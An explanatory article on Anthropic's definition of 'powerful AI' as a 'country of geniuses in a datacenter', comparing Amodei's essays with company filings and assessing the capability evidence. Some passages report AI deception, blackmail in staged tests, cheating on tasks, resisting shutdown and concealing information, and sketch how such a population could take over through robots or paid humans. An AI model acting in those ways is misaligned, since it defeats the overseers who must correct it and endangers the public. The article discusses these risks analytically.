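# Anthropic's "country of geniuses in a datacenter": the definition of powerful AI and what overseeing it would require

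## What Anthropic means by "powerful AI"

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, used the term "powerful AI" for a kind of system that did not yet exist. It would be a model more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running as millions of copies at once, each able to work alone for days or weeks and many times faster than a person. He summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since used both the term and the phrase in its dealings with the US government. The word "country" matters for oversight because a developer that runs millions of capable agents has to limit, watch and if necessary stop all of them, which is a different job from checking the answers of one chatbot. How hard that job would be depends a good deal on what the definition includes, and Amodei and Anthropic have not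 always included the same things.

### Weights, tokens, instances and agents

A large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, usually over weeks or months on many thousands of chips, until the model predicts text well and can do useful work. The result is a large file containing the final weights.

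To use the model, an operator loads the file onto chips and feeds in text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The chips pass the tokens through the weights, compute a probability for every possible next token, pick one, add it to the text and repeat. Because this loop doesn't change the weights, one trained model can run as many copies. The operator can load the same file onto as many groups of chips as it owns, and each group can process many separate streams of text at the same time.

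Each of those streams is an instance, meaning one running copy of the model with its own task and its own working memory, which holds the text it has read and produced so far. Two instances may be doing unrelated work, but they have the same abilities and flaws because they use the same weights. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one instance, so a developer that has just finished training already has the machines to run a great many.

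An agent is an instance that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes a series of actions towards a goal. The model writes an instruction for the tool, ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as more tokens. An agent that books a flight and one that runs a week of experiments both repeat this loop, with different tools and a different number of turns.

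### The definition of October 2024

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on his personal website, is mostly about the benefits of AI: cures for diseases, better mental health, economic growth in poor countries, and better government. He wanted to guess what might happen in the five to ten years after very capable AI arrived, so he had to say what would count as its arrival. He assumed a definition and said there was room to disagree with it. The definition is loose partly because he needed it only as a premise for the essay and had no reason to write a test that an evaluator could run.

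Dario Amodei described powerful AI as a model probably similar in form to the language models of 2024, though it might have a different architecture, be trained differently or consist of several models working together. He gave it six properties.

The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and produce difficult software from scratch. Amodei used "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He noted that researchers dispute whether intelligence is a single thing, but he didn't try to settle the question. The Nobel standard is figurative, since there is no Nobel Prize for programming, mathematics or engineering, and he seems to mean the very top of each field.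 He didn't specify how many fields count as "most".

The model also has every interface available to a person working remotely: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can take and give instructions, order materials, and direct experiments, all more skillfully than the most capable humans. This property combines what the model is able to do with what it is permitted to do, because someone decides whether a given instance has internet access, however well the model can operate a browser.

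The definition also includes autonomy. The model can independently complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would, asking questions when necessary.

Powerful AI has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment, robots and other physical tools through a computer. Amodei thought it could in theory design robots or equipment for its own use.

The fifth property is that the computing resources used to train the model can run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He matched the estimate of millions to the size of the computing clusters that developers were projecting for about 2027. The speed range came from the AI systems he already had, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models tend to be slower and newer chips faster, and he thought the two effects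 had roughly cancelled out so far.

Finally, the copies can work on unrelated tasks or all collaborate as people do. Amodei added that different groups of copies might get extra training for particular jobs. Such training normally changes or adds to the model's weights, so the copies would not all be identical, though they would still share nearly all of their training.

One could check a single instance of a model for intelligence, interfaces, autonomy and control of equipment. The number of instances and their ability to work together are properties of the whole population. Number and speed also depend on hardware as much as on the model, so a developer could have a model that is intelligent enough but too few chips to run millions of copies. A developer could also have models that are fast enough but not intelligent enough, which is closer to the situation in 2024.

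Amodei avoided the more common term AGI (artificial general intelligence) because he found it imprecise and thought it had picked up too much hype and science fiction. Besides "powerful AI", he considered "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". He did not dwell on another difference, which is that people who argue about AGI usually compare one machine with one human and so leave out the number of copies. He has not always kept to his own term, and in 2026 he wrote in passing of everyone having a "superintelligent genius" in their pocket.

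### What slows the country down

The definition includes the caveat that the response time of the physical world, or of the software the model interacts with, may limit the model's speed. For example, a model that processes information a hundred times faster than a biologist still has to wait for cells to grow.

Time spent waiting for something outside can limit how much a faster AI speeds up a task. If a person spends a share w of the task's time waiting, and an AI does the rest s times faster, the whole task goes faster by a factor of 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s). Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, including one hour waiting for an experiment. At 100 times human speed, the other nine hours shrink to about five and a half minutes, but the wait still takes an hour, so the whole task goes about nine times faster. Because of that hour, the task can't go more than ten times faster, however fast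 the AI thinks.

Amodei listed several things that intelligence cannot simply replace, starting with the speed of the outside world. Another is data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and cleverer physicists would have the same problem. Some systems are chaotic, so even with enormous computing power they can be predicted only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and clinical trial rules also slow progress, and physical laws cannot be broken. He used the list to reject two views he thought equally wrong, that such a system would transform the world within days and that it would add very little. He also expected the limits to loosen over time, since a sufficiently capable population of AIs could invent an experimental method that avoids the slow step.

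These delays are only partly reassuring for oversight. They are longest where agents need living cells, factories or other people's consent, and much shorter where the work is software, including a good part of the work of building the next AI model.

### The same definition as a security problem

*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published fifteen months later, in January 2026, turns to the risks of powerful AI. It repeats his 2024 definition almost word for word, without the notes that explained "intelligence" and the speed range, and adds a thought experiment.

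Amodei asked the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state, and having to decide what to worry about, when a literal country of geniuses appears in about 2027. Its population is, say, 50 million, roughly that of South Korea. Amodei did not explain how he arrived at that number. He also raised the standard without saying so. Under his definition, the model beats a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, but each inhabitant of the imagined country is "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". He conceded that the analogy is imperfect, because the motives of such a population could range from complete obedience to something quite alien.

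He thought the adviser should have five worries:

- Autonomy. The country may have goals of its own, and may be hostile. Amodei thought it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, by military means or by influence, and that its lack of a body would not prevent this, since it could take control of existing robots or pay people to act for it.
- Misuse for destruction. The country may do whatever it is told, like a nation of mercenaries, and terrorists may hire some of it. At present the people with the skill to make a biological weapon seldom have the wish to, and he feared that AI would hand the skill to those who have the wish.
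- Misuse for seizing power. A dictator, or a company that has gone rogue, may own the country and use it to dominate everyone else.
- Economic disruption. Even a peaceful country may cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth to an extreme degree, just by taking part in the economy.
- Indirect effects. So much new technology arriving so quickly may destabilise societies in ways that nobody planned.

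The worries about misuse assume that the agents follow instructions. Only the worry about autonomy concerns agents that might not, so it bears most directly on how a developer oversees its own agents. Amodei was concerned because training is imprecise and has already produced deception, blackmail in staged tests and cheating on tasks. He rejected the idea that systems trained to obey will simply obey, but he also rejected the argument that training must produce AI systems that seek power, which he thought rests on hidden assumptions. He did not claim to know how likely a disaster is, but he thought the odds of avoiding one were good with decisive and careful action.

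The figures in the thought experiment do not agree with each other. The definition gives 10 to 100 times human speed. A few paragraphs later, Amodei asked the reader to imagine AI systems operating "hundreds of times faster than humans", and in the same sentence put the resulting advantage at ten cognitive actions to our one. This looks like loose drafting. Waiting time could explain the gap between the last two figures, since agents hundreds of times faster would get through only about ten times as much work if a tenth of it consisted of waiting. But he was counting cognitive actions, which don't involve waiting, and he did not offer this explanation. The difference matters for planning supervision. During one eight-hour night, an instance at ten times human speed does the equivalent of two working weeks, while one at 300 times does more than a working year.

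Press reports tended to drop Amodei's hedges. Fortune (2026) quoted him on "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. In the essay, he imagined a competent official sending those words to a head of state, though he plainly shared the official's alarm. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses would be here within a year or two. Amodei wrote that there was a decent chance of that, and a very strong chance of it arriving within the next few years.

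### Essays and company documents

Both essays appeared on Amodei's own website and are in his own voice. In a third essay in his own voice, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei (2026) called powerful AI likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. (Scaling laws are the observed pattern that models improve as developers put more computing power into them.) A chief executive's essays are good evidence of what a company's leadership thinks, but they are not commitments or official definitions. For those, we have to look at what the company itself has submitted or filed.

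On March 6, 2025, Anthropic (2025) responded to a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for ideas on national AI policy, and included a short section on what it meant by "powerful AI". Anthropic also described powerful AI in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law required for its planned sale of shares to the public, which it filed on October 26, 2026. A Reuters analysis, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, quoted and paraphrased the prospectus's description.

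| Property | Amodei's essays, 2024 and January 2026 | Anthropic to the White House, March 2025 | Anthropic's prospectus, 2026, as Reuters reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Can exceed top human experts in nearly all cognitive domains |
| Digital work | All the interfaces of a remote worker, with more skill than the best humans | Able to navigate all those interfaces; no level of skill given | No mention |
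| Length of task | Hours to weeks, asking for clarification as necessary | Hours to weeks, seeking clarification and feedback when needed | Weeks on end, with little to no human intervention |
| Equipment | Controls existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment | Controls laboratory equipment, robotic systems and manufacturing tools | Controls laboratory equipment, robots and other machines |
| Number and speed | Millions of instances at 10–100 times human speed | No mention | No mention |
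| Working together | Copies act separately or collaborate | No mention | Collaborates with other AI systems |

The 2025 version is easier to satisfy, since a system that only equals a Nobel laureate would count. The larger change is that it leaves out the millions of copies, their speed and their ability to work together. Those were the reasons for the word "country", yet Anthropic kept the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and gave no reason for the omission. The company evidently knew that models run at scale, because in the same document it asked the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and noted that running models for customers would take substantial power beyond what training needs. But an official who read only this definition would picture one very able remote worker, and might reasonably conclude that one attentive manager could supervise it.

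Anthropic predicted the arrival of powerful AI more firmly than Amodei had in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In that 2024 essay, he wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Anthropic similarly wrote in the submission that it expected such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but on the opening page it told the White House that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", that is, by January 2029. When it announced the submission on its website, Anthropic went further and wrote that "we expect" these systems in late 2026 or early 2027. It credited that expectation to Amodei's essay, which contains no such forecast.

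Accounts differ on how candid the prospectus is about the dangers. In The Straits Times, Reuters journalists stressed that nearly a third of it deals with risk factors, including models that resist shutdown or conceal information. Mowshowitz (2026), who has followed the company for years, found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down quite a lot. Both accounts can be right, since a prospectus can list many risks and still treat each as routine.

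Its wording on autonomy, if Reuters paraphrased it fairly, differs from the earlier versions in a way that affects oversight. Amodei's smart employee and the system in the 2025 submission both come back with questions, which give a person a chance to learn what the agent is doing and redirect it. An agent that runs for weeks with little or no human intervention provides few such chances, so whoever is responsible for it has to find out what it is doing by other means.

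## How to judge whether the definition has been met

Amodei's definition lists six properties but sets no threshold for any of them. To judge whether a system meets the definition, we have to turn each property into a question we can answer with evidence. At the end of 2026, the evidence is very strong in mathematics and mixed in software. It is weakest for work that computers can't check, which includes much of what geniuses do.

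### Gaps in the definition

All the properties have to hold at once, because a weakness in any one of them can make a long project fail. Current models are very uneven. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that reach expert level on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. Someone who judges "intelligence" by the best mathematics result and "autonomy" by the best coding agent may be judging two different systems. Amodei allowed for several models working together, so a developer could use one model to cover another's weakness, but then the combination has to pass every test.

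"Most relevant fields" is vaguer still. Amodei named five fields, and under a literal reading, a model that beats the best people in three of them, such as programming, mathematics and engineering, meets the standard even if it writes poor novels and is no use in biology. He probably wanted more than that, since his own examples included good novels.

The other difficulty is that a model can score highly on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) without being able to do a whole job. Amodei made a similar point to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said people had misunderstood his prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code. By his account, it had come true at Anthropic, but he called it a very weak criterion. A model that writes all the code may still leave a person to set up the machines, test the features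 and write the memos. A model that also does 90% of those tasks is far more useful, and even if it did all of them, engineers could still manage the work. We can infer little about one stage from a claim about the stage before it.

### Intelligence

For each field, we can ask whether a model has produced work that leading experts would count among the field's best. In mathematics, one has. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

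According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting. Stepanov's method uses a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge said he replaced that tool with a series of transformations and that Claude calculated how many the argument needed. He credited Claude with the crucial steps and admitted that he was not yet expert in them. The machine-written draft was more than 250,000 pages long, so he published only the code.

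Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis and that the code contains no hidden assumptions. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that, within about a day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library had run the proof through several independent checkers and certified both the statement and the proof. Before awarding its $1 million prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

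Outsiders have confirmed the proof, but we have only Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work, and he works for the company that sells Claude. He says he steered the research towards a promising approach, and we don't know whether Claude would have found it alone. That matters less because Amodei's definition leaves room for a human manager. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. It would be hard to argue now that models can't prove unsolved theorems.

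Mathematics is also unusually well suited to the way developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a model for successful attempts, and so needs a way to determine which attempts succeeded. Software can do that for a proof, and often for a computer program, but not for a novel or a choice of research direction.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, included some work of this second kind in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results come from MIT Technology Review's account, as relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*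 (2026). On novels, Mowshowitz still calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. One critic's taste is weak evidence, but the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks a model has passed.

### Digital work, equipment and cooperation

The definition requires a model to have every interface a remote worker has and to use them more skillfully than the best humans. To test this, an evaluator could give a model a real computer and a whole job, and count how often it finishes without help.

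A model's score can depend greatly on whether a test gives partial credit for each correct step or counts only finished jobs. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time but can't repair its mistakes. Its partial-credit score averages 90%, but it finishes the whole job only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The completion rate is the relevant measure for someone who has asked an agent to file a tax return.

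OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026, November update) estimates that the coding agents used by the company's research staff succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Even these estimates, which OpenAI made about its own products, are well short of the standard, since a human researcher who could launch only a third of their training runs would not be among the best in the world.

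Connecting an agent to a robot or laboratory instrument is easy if the equipment takes commands from software, because the agent can use it like any other tool. It is harder to judge whether the agent would run a good experiment when a sample is contaminated or an instrument drifts. We can't learn this from METR's software tasks or OpenAI's records of AI research.

The number and speed of the copies depend mostly on a developer's chips, so we have to calculate them rather than test the model. Evaluators could test cooperation between copies, but Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that none of its original tasks involved interacting with other agents. Agents at OpenAI already start subagents and hand them work. This shows they can divide up a job, but not whether a thousand of them would do it as well as a thousand people.

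### Autonomy

Amodei wrote of tasks that take hours, days or weeks. METR's time horizon is the closest measure of a model's ability to do such tasks. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has models attempt the same tasks, fits a curve of each model's success rate against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a horizon of 12 hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. The model may need far less time, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can run unattended.

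*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the task length at which models succeed half the time rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Twelve hours is about a day and a half of office work. Few employers would accept a 50% failure rate, so METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, which are much shorter. For Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from early 2026, the 80% horizon was about 4 hours.

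If an agent fails at a constant rate per hour of human work, its horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. An agent with a 50% horizon of H has a 2^(−t/H) chance of completing a task of length t, so its 80% horizon is about 0.32H and its 99% horizon is about 0.015H. To have an 80% chance of completing a 40-hour task, the agent needs a 50% horizon of about 124 hours. For a 99% chance, it needs nearly 2,800 hours, which is well over a working year. Real failures are less regular than this, but an agent that completes half of its week-long tasks is still far from reliable enough for a manager to trust it with a week's work.

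The longest horizons are also the least certain. To place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so few tasks were left to show where its ability ended. Lee pointed out that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, though METR had to estimate how long people would take to do them.

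The scale itself has a further problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive. Recent results are less affected, because the newest models are well past 30 minutes, where the usual assumption fits fairly well.

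Witkin would go further and discard the graph. He objects that METR timed too few people, many of them from its own circle, and that its tasks are unlike real work. METR itself has acknowledged that software scores every task automatically, that few tasks penalize mistakes, and that few require careful use of a scarce resource. These are good reasons not to treat a horizon as a measure of which jobs a model can do, but weaker reasons to ignore the growth, since models became able to solve the same tasks one after another.

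### Working as an employee would

A smart employee takes on an unclear assignment, asks sensible questions and comes back with work that nobody has to redo. The best public evidence on whether agents can do this comes from AI developers, who use their own models for research.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post based this claim on the company's own measurements and gave no success rate that a system must reach to count as an intern. It also reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Amodei's definition lets the agent ask for clarification, so an intervention isn't necessarily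 a failure. But a count of interventions doesn't show how many answered a good question and how many corrected a serious mistake.

According to the November update, the agents' unaided success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers evidently value the agents. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep them for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that the agents struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct. For a supervisor, such mistakes may be worse than an obvious failure, because somebody has to find them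 first.

The technology writer Ramez Naam used figures of this kind to argue against judging AI by its benchmark horizons at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how people timed the tasks. METR timed people with general skill, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. As Naam argues, much of the gap remains unexplained.

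Under the constant failure rate described above, agents that succeed at 46% of tasks of about three hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly 50 minutes, about three times Naam's figure. The gap suggests that the agents also fail at many short tasks, and that length is only part of what makes real work hard.

The reported gains inside Anthropic are more dramatic, but outsiders can see less of the evidence. METR spent 11 weeks there studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and published its report on November 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index that combines many benchmarks. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) says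 METR estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI, and that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That number comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may overestimate their own gains or be speeding up work that wasn't limiting the company's progress.

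METR also found that people remained in control of the research and mostly used the models as assistants. So the study is good evidence that AI speeds up research, but much weaker evidence that AI can lead it.

The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

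The answer matters because Anthropic has set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had already crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

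### Amodei's dates and his critics

In October 2024, Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI was 2026. In January 2026 he put it at one to two years away at the soonest, and in June he thought another year or two of scaling would probably bring it. His earliest date has slipped to about the middle of 2027, a small slip for a forecast of this kind, and he hedged it each time. Anthropic's firmer expectation of late 2026 or early 2027 looks worse, because within a few months models would have to acquire sound research judgement and the ability to work reliably for weeks.

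Amodei gave two main reasons for expecting powerful AI soon. He thought that if the scaling laws continued to hold, AI could surpass people at essentially everything within a few years. He also thought that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and METR's study now gives that claim some outside support. He told Patel he was 90% confident of a country of geniuses within ten years. About half of his remaining doubt was about shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the rest was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a discovery on the scale of CRISPR, the gene-editing method.

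OpenAI's timetable is slower. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, which is a much narrower system than powerful AI.

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that METR was wrong to measure a task's difficulty by the time a person takes to do it, the measure behind many forecasts of short timelines. He also dismissed a prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest mental tasks longer than an hour. On OpenAI's figures he was about right, since agents completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in March 2026. Seven months later they completed twice as many, so the prediction may have been early rather than absurd.

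Naam sees much slower growth in the same company's data because he looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. A rise in success rate from 23% to 46% makes an agent far more useful but barely changes that length. Both readings are fair, but for oversight, Naam's is probably the better guide to how much checking people still have to do, and the other reading is probably the better guide to how much work they will hand over anyway.

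Sceptics are usually told that forecasters keep underestimating AI, even those who expect a lot of it. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that by March she found the software engineering predictions she had made for 2026 on January 14 much too conservative. That record is a reason to be wary of long timelines for software. It is weaker evidence against doubts about AI's judgement, because most of the surprises came on tasks that software can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures but warned that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way.

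Much therefore depends on whether skill at checkable work carries over to work that is harder to check. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already saw substantial carry-over. METR's results on designing evaluations and scoring arguments are evidence against it, though they cover only two kinds of task. If models start to do well on those tasks, that will be stronger evidence for Amodei's dates than another doubling of the time horizon.

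| Property | Best evidence at the end of 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields | Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, certified by outside groups; METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful | Partly met: met in mathematics, not shown in writing or research judgement |
| Digital work, with more skill than the best humans | Unaided success from 25% to 79% depending on the task, self-reported by OpenAI | Partly met |
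| Autonomy over hours, days or weeks | METR's 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, as reported by Lee | Partly met: met for some tasks of several hours, not shown for weeks |
| Working as a smart employee would | Unaided success of 35% on research tasks of four to eight hours, self-reported by OpenAI | Partly met |
| Control of physical equipment | METR's software tasks and OpenAI's research records don't test it | Not shown |
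| Copies that work together | OpenAI's agents start subagents and hand them work, self-reported by OpenAI | Partly met |
| All properties in one system | Models remain uneven, as Morris and colleagues describe | Not shown |

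## Estimating how many agents could run, and how fast

We can use simple arithmetic to estimate how many copies of a model a developer could run, and how fast, even before anyone has built the model. This estimate supports Amodei's claim that the hardware used to train the model could run millions of copies, but only if each works at about human speed. At 10 to 100 times human speed, which he also specified, the same hardware could run far fewer.

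### Running a model on the hardware that trained it

When a model processes a token, the chips do about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of its parameters (weights). A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token. Training adds a backward pass through the model to calculate how to change each weight. This takes about 4N more operations per token, for a total of about 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

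If training takes T seconds, the hardware performs 6ND/T operations a second. When the developer uses it to run the finished model, at 2N operations per token, it can process

(6ND / T) ÷ 2N = 3D / T tokens a second.

The size of the model cancels out of the estimate. A bigger model takes more compute to run, but the developer also needed more hardware to train it. Hardware that processed D tokens in T seconds during training can process tokens three times as fast when running the trained model, because it skips the backward pass.

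Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. These round numbers don't describe any particular model. The hardware could then process about 11.6 million tokens a second. The table uses 5 tokens a second for human speed, which is roughly the pace of reading.

| Speed of each copy | Tokens a second per copy | Copies on the training hardware | Hardware needed for a million copies |
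|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 5 | 2.3 million | 0.4 times as much |
| 10 times | 50 | 230,000 | 4.3 times as much |
| 100 times | 500 | 23,000 | 43 times as much |

All the agents share one token budget, so a developer that runs more of them has to run each one more slowly. Running the 50 million agents in Amodei's imagined country at even ten times human speed would take over 200 times the hardware in this example. Amodei estimated the number of agents and their speed separately, and didn't show that one cluster could supply both.

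"Human speed" is an imprecise unit. *Counting AGIs*, an essay written for a course on AI safety, collects benchmarks ranging from 1.16 tokens a second, for typing, to 13.33, an allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. Depending on the benchmark, the example hardware could run between 870,000 and 10 million copies at human speed. The choice of benchmark also affects Amodei's speed range. A model that writes a 500-word page in 20 seconds is about 29 times as fast as a typist but less than 7 times as fast as a reader.

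Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation for GPT-4, which the same essay sets out. He assumed a training run of 115 days and a model with 500 billion parameters, and found that the hardware could process about 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second. The formula above gives the same 3 million if GPT-4 trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Davidson used. (The essay gives the cost of training as 2ND, which omits the backward pass, but Davidson's parameter count only fits 6ND.)

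### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only arithmetic, but chips also have to move data. To produce a token, they must load the model's weights from memory, and for a single instance this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore run instances in batches, loading the weights once to produce the next token for hundreds of them. A large batch reduces the chip time needed per token but slows each instance, because the chips have to read the working memory of every instance in the batch before any of them gets its next token.

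Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked through an example of this trade-off for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He imagined 1,000 specialised chips running a model with 10 trillion parameters. With large batches, they could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. With small batches, and the weights spread over groups of ten chips, they could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy is then 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. The simple formula, which keeps total output constant, therefore overestimates how many very fast copies could run.

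Long tasks also use more memory. In Dean's example, each copy has a working memory of 20,000 tokens, which occupies about 25 gigabytes. An agent that has worked for days may need to keep much more text in working memory. If the average were 200,000 tokens and memory use grew in proportion, the same chips could hold a tenth as many copies.

Partly for these reasons, chips do less useful arithmetic when running a model than when training one. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumed that chips achieve 5 to 30% of their theoretical maximum when running models. If they achieve 40% in training and 10% when running the model, the formula overstates the number of agents by a factor of four.

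Reinforcement learning can cause the opposite error, an underestimate of the hardware. The model has to write many attempts to learn from, and 6ND doesn't include the computation used to write them. Dean expected the stages after initial training, where developers use this method, to take 60% of a leading company's training computation in 2026. The estimate will be too low if it counts the tokens from initial training but the days from the whole process.

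For sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each token, N still cancels out as long as it means the active weights throughout, although the chips need enough memory for all of them. Using the wrong count can change the estimate greatly. *Counting AGIs* estimated that about 52,000 copies of GPT-4 could run if all of its rumoured 1.76 trillion parameters are used for each token, and 518,000 if only a tenth are.

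Developers also use their chips for other work. Dean guessed that in 2026 a leading company would spend 40% of its computation on training runs, 28% on serving customers and only 4% on running agents for its own research. But an agent waiting for a program to finish uses almost no computation, so an operator can keep more agents going than it could run at full speed at once.

A developer might also use more than its training hardware. *Counting AGIs* largely dismissed this possibility because competitors would keep their own chips. A reader commented on the essay that a company whose AI could do any remote job would earn enough to outbid everyone else for rented chips. The reader's argument is stronger, at least if no government intervenes. There would be plenty of chips to rent because much of the world's AI hardware currently serves other companies and other kinds of model, as Epoch AI's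 *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains.

### Published estimates

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (June 2023), Steinhardt forecast what a large language model would be like in 2030. He expected it to process words about 5 times as fast as a person, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times, and thought its developer could raise this to 125 times by paying five times more per operation. He also expected the developer to have enough computing power for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, give or take a factor of about five. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, an essay on his forecast, notes that he expected copies of the model to finish this work in 2.4 months. At 5 times human speed, that would take 1.8 million copies.

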